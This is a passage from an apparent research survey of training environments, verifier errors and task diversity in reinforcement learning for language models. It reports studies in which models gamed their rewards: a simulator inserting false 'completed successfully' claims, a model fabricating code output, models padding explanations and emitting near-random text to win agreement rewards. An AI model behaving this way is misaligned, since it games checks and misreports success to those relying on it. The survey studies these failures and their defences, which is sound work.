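A task counts as falsely feasible if the original search passed it but both the second search and the authors rejected it. The rate would be higher if one rejection were enough to count. In a sample of 240 replayed tasks, 2.3% is only five or six tasks, and the reported margin of 0.6 points is narrower than a sample of that size would normally give. But the drop from 12.4% is far too large to be chance. The authors did the replay themselves, so an outside audit would be stronger evidence.

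Even a correct feasibility rate can be misleading, because a site with one working route may still be nearly unusable. When Zhang and colleagues applied only the simple code checks and the resulting repairs, the feasibility rate rose from 48.6% to 53.2%, but the share of tasks that people completed fell from 36.9% to 27.2%. With the full method, people completed 91.4% of tasks.

### Effects on agents trained in the repaired sites

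Zhang and colleagues trained a small policy, with fewer than 10 million parameters, that chooses among the links, buttons and fields on a page. They then tested it on three existing web benchmarks without further training.

| Training | WebArena (subset) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for completion | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
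| Repaired sites, reward for progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Some of the improvement came from the reward for progress, so the gap between the first and last rows overstates the effect of repair. Repair with completion rewards accounts for a little over half the gain on WebShop and MiniWoB++. On WebArena it accounts for 2.3 of the 6.2 points, and the margins of error for those two results overlap. The transfer results also don't specify which kind of reward the policy received on the raw sites, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of repair. All three benchmarks are research environments, so they provide an external check but not a test on live commercial websites.

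Reinforcement learning on the raw sites brought little benefit. A policy of the same kind that only imitated recorded attempts on generated sites scored 11.9%, 30.4% and 39.8%, about the same as the policy in the first row.

Zhang and colleagues removed the checks one at a time to find out which mattered, and tested the resulting policies on held-out generated sites. The success rate was 58.7% with the full method and 38.5% without the feasibility check. Removing the rule check on database changes lowered success to 48.1%, but the share of feasible tasks only fell from 94.8% to 93.9%, so a team that tracked feasibility alone would have missed this fault.

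They also put defects back into repaired sites, one type at a time. Content defects, such as an invalid price or placeholder text, were the most common in the raw sites but did only modest harm. Missing submit buttons and unreachable forms were rarer but did the most damage, because they made sensible attempts fail. The total number of defects is therefore a poor guide to whether a site is fit for training.

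### Scoring language models that act as environments

Reviewers can inspect the code and database of a generated website. If a language model instead writes each of the environment's responses itself, reviewers can only check them by comparing them with a real system's output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this, AgentWorldBench, along with Alibaba's own simulator models. The benchmark covers 2,170 steps in seven domains: terminals, software projects, web search, tool calls, and Android, web and desktop interfaces.

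To build it, Zuo and colleagues had strong agents attempt tasks from nine existing benchmarks in real environments and recorded every action and response. The tested model receives the history up to a certain action and predicts what the environment returned. For the text-based domains, they sampled the first and last steps of each recording and three in between. The first step tests whether the model can start a plausible world, and the last requires it to take the whole history into account.

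GPT-5.2 then compares the prediction with the real response and rates the prediction's format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality from 1 to 5. The average is converted to a score out of 100. GPT-5.2 is instructed to be stricter about details that the predicting model could have worked out. For example, the contents of a file that the agent wrote earlier must match exactly, but a preinstalled program's version number only has to be plausible, and a process number only has to look like a process number.

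Zuo and colleagues' own model, Qwen-AgentWorld-397B-A17B, scored highest at 58.7, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.8. Scores varied far more between domains than between the leading models. The top score was 70.1 for tool calls and 68.5 for software projects, but only 37.8 for web search, where the simulator has to predict what a search engine would find. Factual accuracy was the lowest of the five ratings.

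The narrow lead over GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that the specialized model is the better simulator. Zuo and colleagues designed the benchmark, and 90% of the reward in the last stage of the model's training came from the same five ratings. The evidence that this training helps in general is stronger, since it raised the smaller model's score from 47.7 to 56.4. The choice of judge probably has little effect on the ranking. Two other judges gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 but put the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99.

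A simulator trained against a judge also learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions because the judge rated them more highly. This error is dangerous because an agent trained in the simulator would see reports of success for operations that had not succeeded. Zuo and colleagues countered it with exact checks on part of the data and stricter instructions for the judge.

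The AgentWorldBench score is an average rating, not a share of correct steps, so it can't be used in the formula for accumulating errors. The benchmark also supplies the real history at every step, so it doesn't show how well a simulator performs when its own earlier mistakes remain in the history. Other researchers have tested this more directly. EnvSimBench, according to *GlobeBench* (2026), scores the text the environment returns separately from the change in its state. *World Agent* (2026) tests whether models can keep a world running over many rounds, and counts a run as derailed if its completion score reaches 0.5 in the first round but later falls below 0.2.

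Long and colleagues let an agent play two text games inside a simulation, then replayed its actions in the real games to see whether they were still valid. More actions were valid when the simulator kept an explicit record of the state and checked each change to it than when a model predicted every response from a single long prompt. Replay is a good test of accumulated error, but checking validity alone misses cases where an action is valid in both environments but has different consequences.

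### Training in a simulation and testing outside it

Zuo and colleagues also trained agents in worlds that their model simulated and tested them in real ones. The earlier paper *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a reasoning model simulates the environment for reinforcement learning, without data from the actual test system.

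In the first experiment, an agent learned to use software tools. Before training, it completed 32.4% of tasks on Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 applications, and 21.5% on MCPMark, a set of 127 multi-step tasks. Training in the plain simulation changed these scores to 31.5% and 24.6%, which Zuo and colleagues consider no meaningful gain. They then gave the simulator detailed instructions for each task, including which errors to introduce, which results to hold back, and what the final state should be if the agent succeeded. After training in this version, the agent scored 36.1% on Tool Decathlon and 33.8% on MCPMark.

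They attribute the difference to grounding, because without the instructions the simulator lacked the information to respond faithfully. This is plausible, but the instructions also made the practice harder and more varied, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from more accurate responses.

A second experiment tested the effect of accuracy more directly by comparing two simulators. Zuo and colleagues generated 4,000 simulated workspaces for OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and trained the same agent with each simulator. Training with Qwen3.6-Plus, which scored 50.8 for fidelity on AgentWorldBench, raised the agent's result on one external benchmark from 65.4 to 66.7 and left its result on a second unchanged at about 48. Training with the specialized simulator, which scored 58.7, raised the results to 69.7 and 55.0. The simulator with the higher fidelity score trained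 the better agent, but two simulators are too few to establish a general relationship.

In the third experiment, Zuo and colleagues deliberately made the simulation unlike the real system. The agent learned web research in 1,000 invented worlds, with made-up companies, products and statistics, so it couldn't answer from memory. They instructed the simulator to keep complete answers out of the search results, so the agent had to open the pages. Over the first 60 steps, this agent reached 50.3% on a benchmark of real web research, while an agent trained on a live search engine reached 45.6%. The scores measure how accurately and completely the agents filled in a table of facts.

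This result is the best argument against treating fidelity as the goal. A real search engine often puts the answer in its summary, and the agent trained on one went from opening 2.5 pages per attempt to 1.5. The agent trained in the less realistic environment went from 2.5 to 4.0, which is a more useful habit for a task that requires complete information.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the simulator's effect. A live search engine can't answer questions about invented companies, so the two agents must have trained on different questions. The distortion was also limited, because the invented facts were consistent with each other and opening a page still gave the agent what it needed. Zuo and colleagues changed how much work success required, without rewarding anything that would fail on the real web. A simulator that places an order when the agent submits an empty form does reward behavior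 that would fail there.

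## Does the verifier stay accurate as the model trains against it?

A verifier's errors do more harm as the policy learns to repeat the attempts they wrongly reward. Faults in an environment have the same effect, as when a simulated shop records an order for an empty form and the agent learns to submit more empty forms. An audit before training measures a verifier's errors on the attempts available at the time, but training changes what the policy produces.

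How the verifier's accuracy changes depends on where the reward comes from. A fixed verifier, such as a test suite or a frozen judge model, applies the same rule throughout, but the policy may learn to produce outputs that the rule scores incorrectly. Some teams retrain the verifier alongside the policy. Others have no separate verifier and reward the policy for giving answers that agree with one another or for being confident, so every update to the policy also changes the rule that scores it.

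### The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong

Let p be the policy's true accuracy, f the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, and m the share of correct attempts that it rejects. (The earlier formula for the chance of acceptance called these error rates FP and FN.) Then

wrong share of rewarded attempts = (1 − p)f / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Suppose 20% of the policy's attempts are correct and the verifier accepts all of them. If it also accepts 5% of the wrong attempts (f = 5%), then 20 correct and 4 wrong attempts pass out of every 100, so about 17% of the rewards go to wrong attempts. With f = 30%, 24 wrong attempts pass and the share is 55%. False negatives also raise this share. If the verifier with f = 5% rejected half of the correct attempts, 4 of every 14 rewards (29%) would go to wrong ones.

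This share is easy to confuse with f. The 26.1% in the SWE-Gym audit was a share of passing patches, so it can't be compared with a false-positive rate, which is a share of wrong attempts.

The false positive rate f is the share of the policy's wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, so it depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer and rejects every other kind. If that kind makes up 5% of the untrained policy's wrong attempts, f is 5%. If training raises that share to 60%, f rises to 60% with no change to the verifier. If accuracy meanwhile rises from 20% to 30%, average reward rises from 24% to 72%, and the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong rises from 17% to 58%. Retesting the verifier on the original attempts would still give 5%, so f has to be measured on the current policy's outputs.

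### Random errors

If a verifier's errors are random, the policy can't learn to trigger them, so the false positive rate f and the false negative rate m stay constant. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyzes this case. A correct attempt earns the reward with probability 1 − m and a wrong one with probability f, and the difference, J = 1 − m − f, is called Youden's index. In GRPO, the expected advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

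Updates favor correct attempts when J is positive, have no overall direction when it is zero, and favor wrong attempts when it is negative. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, random errors slow learning but don't change its final outcome as long as J is positive.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with randomly flipped test results. Each figure is the average of five runs.

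| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results support the prediction about the sign of J. The evidence that noisy and clean training ultimately lead to equal performance is weaker, because every noisy run was still behind the clean one after 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues say they don't know where the curves would eventually settle.

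### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifier errors that the policy can learn to trigger or avoid. Their tasks were sums of long decimals, which a program can check exactly, and they introduced errors into this exact verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. Without the added errors, both models improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%.

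Systematic false negatives only delayed learning, much as random errors did. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive text that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy gets no reward for outputs that the verifier rejects, so it moves away from them if it has an alternative. It would have no alternative if the verifier rejected every answer in a whole subject.

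Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one, f rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned a reward, which left few groups with a gradient, and accuracy stalled well below the level reached with the exact verifier.

In other runs the verifier accepted any output that contained a certain word, and the effect on accuracy depended on what else the model wrote with that word. When the word was a polite opening, the reasoning stayed mostly sound and accuracy leveled off. When the word was associated with programming, the model learned to write code that it couldn't run and make up the output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

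Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the untrained model's outputs contain the pattern, and whether the outputs that contain it score above or below average on the exact check. When those outputs scored below average, training collapsed if the pattern was common, but the pattern tended to die out if it was rare. When they scored above average, training usually plateaued. A team could take both measurements before training, but only for a pattern it already suspected.

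The verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at the start than the one that accepted them on both sides, but it trained a worse model, especially with OLMo. Its one-sided errors probably taught the model to guess too high or too low.

Using the exact verifier for one step in every ten rescued most of the runs that had leveled off. The runs that collapsed needed it every second step. In most cases f still rose to 100%, because the model learned to produce the pattern and correct reasoning together. A high f is less serious when the policy makes few mistakes. When 90% of the policy's attempts are correct, even a verifier that accepts everything gives only 10% of its rewards to wrong attempts.

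These findings don't contradict Rad and colleagues' formula, which gives the direction of learning for the current values of f and m. If f reaches 100%, J can't be above zero and learning stops, as it did in the plateaus. But Rad and colleagues held f and m constant in their experiments, so tolerance to random errors is little evidence of tolerance to errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

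The distinction between random and patterned errors doesn't explain every result. The false positives in Zhang's leaky-tests experiment also followed a pattern, but training did not make them more common.

### Errors that many tasks share

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest in *Wrong the Same Way* that an error spreads if the verifier accepts the same mistake on many tasks. They trained a model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The model was small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer, which did not change the verifier's error rate if every possible answer counts equally.

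Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own rewarded wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one rewarded wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0% after training and accuracy averaged 84.0%. Runs with the shared answer varied widely, and five of the ten finished below 12.8%. The difference was clearer at three times the learning rate, where the share rose by 60 points with a shared wrong answer and fell by about 10 points with separate ones. At even higher learning rates, separate wrong answers also became more common.

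Training on one problem affects the others because every problem updates the same weights. Training on a problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer on all of them, and training on a problem that rejects it has the opposite effect. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared the mistake no longer mattered.

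This could reconcile the earlier studies. A verifier that accepts near misses or a particular word does so on every problem, whereas a test suite that misses errors may accept a different wrong program on each task. Li and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured how widely the errors in the earlier studies are shared. In Li and colleagues' tiny model, a shared error is always the same answer. Programs that look different can share a flaw, such as mishandling empty inputs, and it isn't known whether such flaws spread in the same way.

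The finding suggests that shared errors should be repaired before isolated ones. The researchers compared two repairs that each removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Removing the shared error left the model at 98.7% accuracy, while removing isolated errors left it at 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. Training reward was at least 97.3% in all these cases, so it would not have shown which repair was better.

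### Training while an exact verifier keeps score

In most settings, nobody can measure f during training because no exact verifier exists. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task that is more complex than arithmetic but still has an exact verifier.

The model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action. The program bases its decision on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations, which can combine in 124,416 ways. A computer can check every combination and find every smallest set of features that settles the decision. Under the exact score, an explanation gains points for citing the features that mattered and loses points for citing others.

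The researchers then made seven kinds of faulty verifier. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each one for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored every attempt without affecting training. The final test used 96 cases from access-control programs that the model hadn't trained on. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where a table cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

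| Training verifier | Score it reported late in training | True score on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards citing enough features to settle the decision | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards citing the features that mattered, ignores extra ones | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the stated decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.814 | 0.821 |
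| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| Uses an outdated program with one rule missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.961, 0.975 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 1.000 | 0.865 |

Training against the two verifiers that ignored surplus features raised reward but lowered true quality. The model learned to cite more features, going from about six to 7.5 in one run and from about five to 8.6 in another. An explanation that cites nearly every feature will include the ones that mattered, so these verifiers gave it a nearly perfect score.

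The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. The model already stated the right decision almost every time, so all the attempts in a group earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal.

The verifier with the missing rule gave low scores but still trained a good model, because it mostly ranked explanations in the right order, and GRPO depends more on the order of the scores than on their level. The language model judge also did no measurable harm, but it was tested in only one run.

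Random misreading did harm here. With a 15% chance of misreading each feature, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misread feature, and the final scores were as low as those from the verifiers that ignored surplus features. But the noisy verifiers' own scores were also low, which would prompt a team to investigate, while the other verifiers reported near-perfect scores.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each verifier on explanations whose true scores they knew. They measured how often it scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting each tie as half an error. The error rate was 50%, the same as chance, for the verifier that checked only the decision, and 21% for the one that rewarded citing enough features. They also recorded whether each verifier scored too high or too low on average, and ran a short trial to see how often all rewards in a group were equal.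 Together, these measurements indicated what kind of failure to expect.

They did not predict the size of the loss. In the original runs, training with the verifier that rewarded citing enough features lowered the model's true score by 0.218 points compared with exact training. Ten later comparisons with different software and settings all showed a loss, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 points, and in seven it was more than two standard errors from zero. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller losses, but the evidence supported none of them. All the trained models had about 4 billion parameters, and several rows in the table are each based on one run, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

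An outside benchmark could have missed the problem. In a test on real, publicly available access rules, the model that over-cited had the highest overall score, 0.779, because it found almost every relevant feature, which outweighed the many irrelevant ones it cited. Its precision, the share of cited features that were relevant, was tied for the lowest.

### What the training record can reveal

Without an exact verifier, a team might hope to find false positives in its training logs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the logs alone can't guarantee this, however complete they are. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

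The record of a training run isn't enough to tell whether the verifier is accurate. Two runs can have the same attempts, scores, probabilities and gradients even if every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other, because the verifier gives the same rewards in both. A monitor that uses only this record will reach the same conclusion about both runs, so it will be wrong about one of them. The record also isn't enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong, so no automatic correction based on it is guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also reducing correct ones.

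This limits what the data can prove, but a team may still have good grounds for suspicion. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the rising number of cited features was a useful warning because they knew, from outside the training record, that a good explanation leaves out irrelevant features.

Moya and colleagues also work out when a model's reward rises while its accuracy falls. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, so the model's accuracy equals the acceptance rate multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the acceptance rate doubles from 24% to 48%, accuracy falls below its original 20% once more than 58% of accepted answers are wrong. Wrong answers can also reinforce themselves, because they influence the next update more as their share of the rewards grows.

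To break this cycle, a team needs correctness labels from another source. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers and adding a correction to each update. The correction makes the wrong answers found in the audit less likely. They calculate the correction so that, to first order, it doesn't slow the rise in acceptance.

The researchers tested the correction on a 500-million-parameter language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 95.2% were correct even when the audit covered only a quarter of the accepted answers. They designed this task to make the shortcut easy, and their audit labels were always right. Human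 or model auditors would make mistakes, which would weaken the correction.

### Rewards for agreement and confidence

When the policy supplies its own reward, the scoring rule changes with every update. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each math problem 32 times and used the most common answer as the label, as in R-Zero. They chose a new label from the policy's latest answers each time they used a problem, whereas R-Zero keeps its labels fixed while the solver trains.

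The method worked well at first. On two of three training sets, the model's best score on held-out competition problems was about the same as with correct labels. On the third, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the model kept pace with one trained on correct labels for 400 to 600 steps, then got worse while the other kept improving. At its peak, it reached about 75% of the other model's final result.

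Majority voting explains both the early gain and the later loss. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer to a problem 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. The majority answer among 32 attempts will usually be correct, so it is a more reliable label than a single attempt. If the percentages are reversed, the majority answer will usually be wrong, and training on it will make the next vote even more one-sided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a formal result that training on majority votes drives the policy toward whichever answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong.

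On DAPO, accuracy fell just as training reward suddenly jumped. Shafayat and colleagues found that by then the model was writing nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question, which was enough to earn the reward for agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a subtler version in a model trained on science problems. In two attempts at different problems, the reasoning reached the correct result, but the final answer was 0 both times. All the attempts agreed on 0, so they earned full reward.

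Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to choose when to stop. This keeps the early gain, but the method then depends on correct labels after all.

Rewards based on the policy's confidence have a similar problem, because a policy can become more confident without becoming more accurate. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, notes that such signals describe the model itself, so they are only indirectly connected to success at the task. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still disagree about when training without labels works, and the known failures include collapse and the loss of correct answers.

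### Verifiers trained alongside the policy

A team can retrain the verifier on the policy's recent attempts so that it learns to reject new kinds of mistakes. The idea predates current language models. According to Wan and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues repeatedly trained a reward model on human comparisons and then trained the policy on that model's predictions. PEBBLE, a later robotics method, rescores all stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so that old and new rewards reflect the same standard.

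RL Tango (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies joint training to language models by alternately training one model that solves problems and another that judges the solutions step by step. The judge is rewarded when its overall verdict matches the known answer, and its judgments of individual steps count toward the solver's reward. The known answers prevent the two models from agreeing on wrong results. But the step judgments aren't checked against outside labels, so they could still become less accurate.

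Joint training makes verifier accuracy harder to track because a change in f can come from either model. To separate the two, a team can save old versions of the verifier and old attempts, and score every combination. The false-positive rates in this example are invented:

| | Wrong attempts from step 0 | Wrong attempts from step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier from step 0 | 5% | 40% |
| Verifier from step 500 | 20% | 6% |

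The full table shows that the policy had learned to fool the original verifier and that retraining the verifier fixed this. It also shows that the new verifier accepts old mistakes that the original caught, so the policy could return to them. Testing each verifier only on attempts from the same period would give 5% and then 6%, which would hide both changes.

Theory offers little guidance here. Rad and colleagues' formula allows f and m to change over time, but they left to future work the case where the policy and the verifier change together.

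### Scoring with an unseen panel

When no exact verifier exists, a team can compare the training verifier with a panel of other judges. The training verifier still sets the reward, but at regular intervals the panel also scores a random sample of attempts. The sample should include some that the training verifier rejected, because false negatives can only be found among those. If the training verifier's average score rises and the panel's doesn't, the policy is probably learning to satisfy the verifier rather than do the task. Arunkumar and colleagues note that Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) used a panel as the reference in this way, to separate the verifier's errors from flaws in the written criteria it applied.

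The panel has to stay out of training completely. A team that uses it to choose between checkpoints will tend to choose those that happen to fool the panel.

A panel of judges helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts 2.8%. If they all fail on the same answers, the vote still accepts 10%, and adding more judges with the same errors won't help. Language models, even from different companies, may share errors because they learned from similar text.

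Training can make this worse because the policy learns to produce answers that satisfy the training verifier, and these will also satisfy the panel if it has similar weaknesses. A judge may therefore be much more accurate on ordinary mistakes than on those that training produces. Egashira and colleagues cite a study of math verifiers in which language models were more accurate than rule-based programs on a fixed set of answers, but were easier to exploit and so led to worse results after training.

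Shared errors can even make a deteriorating verifier appear to improve. Suppose that early in training 17% of rewarded attempts are wrong, and the panel catches 80% of them while wrongly rejecting 2% of the correct ones. It will reject about 15% of rewarded attempts. Later, 55% are wrong, but the panel catches only 20% of them because it shares the verifier's errors. It now disagrees with the verifier on only about 12% of rewarded attempts, although the share that are wrong has more than tripled.

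Moya and colleagues' argument also applies here. If the training verifier and every member of the panel accept an answer, a team can't tell from their verdicts alone whether it is correct. The team therefore has to check some of the unanimously accepted attempts in a different way, such as running the code on new inputs, comparing the answer with a trusted solution, or asking an expert. If a reliable check of 300 randomly chosen rewarded attempts finds no errors, probably less than about 1% of rewarded attempts are wrong. This estimate holds only for the version of the policy that produced those attempts.

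## Are the tasks still varied, or only worded differently?

A policy can't learn much from a thousand versions of the same problem, even with a perfect verifier. Models that write their own training tasks tend to produce such versions, because each update makes the kinds of task that earned a high reward more common. R-Zero penalizes similar wording within a batch, but that doesn't prevent this. Mishra (2026) reran R-Zero in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* and grouped its problems by meaning. One group held 951 problems, and almost all of them were to find the smallest number n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

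### Words, meaning and skill

Two tasks can differ in their wording, in what they ask, or in the skill they require. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, a study of repetition in R-Zero, give examples of problems that look different but need the same skill. In shortened form, they include:

| Problem | Another version | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Find the number of ways to arrange the letters of MATHEMATICS with no two vowels adjacent | How many ways can you arrange those letters with no two vowels adjacent? | Wording |
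| Find the smallest n where 3 divides n, 4 divides n+1 and 5 divides n+2 | The same, with 5, 7 and 11 | Numbers |
| Paint 10 houses in a row with 3 colors so that no neighbors match | A mayor assigns colors from a palette of 10 to 20 numbered houses so that no neighbors match | Story and numbers |

A policy that can solve one problem in a row of the table can usually solve the other, although new numbers keep it from memorizing a single answer.

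Skill is also the hardest of the three to measure. A program can count shared words, and a language model can estimate whether two texts mean similar things, but recognizing that two story problems need the same mathematics requires some knowledge of how to solve them.

### Four measures of variety

Self-BLEU measures how similar the wording of the tasks in a collection is. BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences, usually of up to four words, one text shares with another. Self-BLEU compares each task with the others and averages the results. It is 1 when all the tasks are identical and close to 0 when they share no phrases. The two MATHEMATICS problems have a BLEU score of about 0.69, high enough to mark them as similar, but the two house problems score far lower even though they need the same method.

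Embedding distance measures variety in meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and the distance is 1 minus the similarity. Researchers often average this distance over all pairs of tasks.

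Once a collection has more than a few kinds of task, adding more kinds raises the average distance between tasks only slightly. If a large collection has k equally common kinds, and the distance is 0 between tasks of the same kind and 1 between tasks of different kinds, the average is about 1 − 1/k. Going from 2 kinds to 10 raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, but going from 10 to 100 raises it only to 0.99.

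*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items. The tests varied, one at a time, the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how different the categories were. Average pairwise distance, the most common measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Graph entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, did best overall. The tests used simulated data and Wikipedia text, so the ranking may differ for math problems or coding tasks.

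Novelty measures how far new tasks are from past ones. A common version is the share of new tasks that are more than a chosen distance, such as 0.3, from the closest earlier task. It doesn't compare the new tasks with one another, so a hundred copies of one new problem would all count as novel.

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct kinds of task a collection contains. Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts the idea from ecology, where researchers calculate an effective number of species. For n tasks, the calculation starts with a table of the similarity between every pair, with 1 for each task compared with itself. Dividing this matrix by n gives a new matrix whose eigenvalues, written λ, add up to 1. Then

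Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The score is 1 if all the tasks are identical and n if they are all unrelated. Suppose there are four tasks, A and a copy of A, and B and a copy of B, and that A and B are unrelated:

| | A | Copy of A | B | Copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy of B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Dividing them by four gives ½, ½, 0 and 0. The zeros contribute nothing, so −Σ λ log λ is −2 × ½ log ½, which equals log 2. The score is exp(log 2) = 2, so the four tasks count as two kinds.

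A lower Vendi score can mean that the kinds of task have become more alike or that one kind has become dominant. If A and B had a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues would be ¾ and ¼, and the score would fall to about 1.75. Three copies of A and one unrelated B produce the same eigenvalues and the same score. The score also depends on the embedding model, so it is more useful for comparing collections than for counting skills.

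### One batch and the whole run

All of these measures can be misleading if a team applies them only within each batch. Suppose a proposer writes ten unrelated problems, so the batch has a Vendi score of 10. If it writes versions of the same ten problems in each of the next 49 batches, every batch still scores 10. Pooling all 500 problems also gives about 10, which shows that the later batches added almost no variety.

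R-Zero penalizes each problem by the share of the current batch with similar wording, so it misses repetition of problems from earlier batches. Li and colleagues found that the penalty fell over successive rounds of training, suggesting growing variety, while repetition in the skills required rose both within rounds and across them.

GPT-4o also judged whether each new problem duplicated any of its three closest matches from earlier rounds. The share judged duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. These levels are high partly because the instructions counted any two problems with the same core technique as duplicates and told the judge to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The stock of earlier problems also grows each round, so a new problem is more likely to have a close match even if the proposer hasn't changed, but this can't explain the rise in repetition within rounds.

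### Comparing solutions and remembering past tasks

R-Diverse, the system Li and colleagues built, compares problems by their solutions. A code-writing model translates each problem into a short Python program that would solve it. The numbers in the problem become inputs to the program, and names such as "apples" become x and y. Another model converts the program into an embedding. A problem about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits therefore gets an embedding close to that of a problem about cars and motorcycles.

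R-Diverse also keeps the embeddings of past problems that passed the difficulty filter. A new problem's penalty for resembling them is

½ × (highest similarity to one past problem − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity to all past problems − 0.25)

where either term counts as zero if it would be negative. The highest similarity catches a near copy of one problem. The average discourages the proposer from returning to a crowded area, even with a problem that doesn't closely match any single predecessor. R-Diverse subtracts this penalty from the proposer's reward, along with a penalty for repetition within the batch.

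The table gives average scores on seven math benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero, five rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

After three rounds, R-Diverse led R-Zero by only 1.6 points with the smaller model and 0.7 with the larger one. Most of its later advantage with the smaller model came from R-Zero's decline. Some of the benchmarks are also noisy. For example, the smaller R-Diverse model scored 2.2 on the 2025 AIME after two rounds and 16.0 after four.

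The memory of past problems and the comparison of solution programs both seem to help. With the smaller model, removing the memory lowered the final average by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison lowered it by 2.1. The memory also supplied 30% of the training problems in each round, to keep the solver from forgetting earlier skills. Without these repeated problems, the average was 1.4 points lower.

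The evidence that R-Diverse made the problems more varied is less independent than the benchmark results. Two of the main repetition measures use the same program embeddings that determined the proposer's penalty, so the proposer was trained to improve them. GPT-4o's judgments are a better check, and the share it labeled as duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, but the same embeddings were used to select the past problems it saw. The method also requires tasks that a short program can represent, a limitation Li and colleagues acknowledge.

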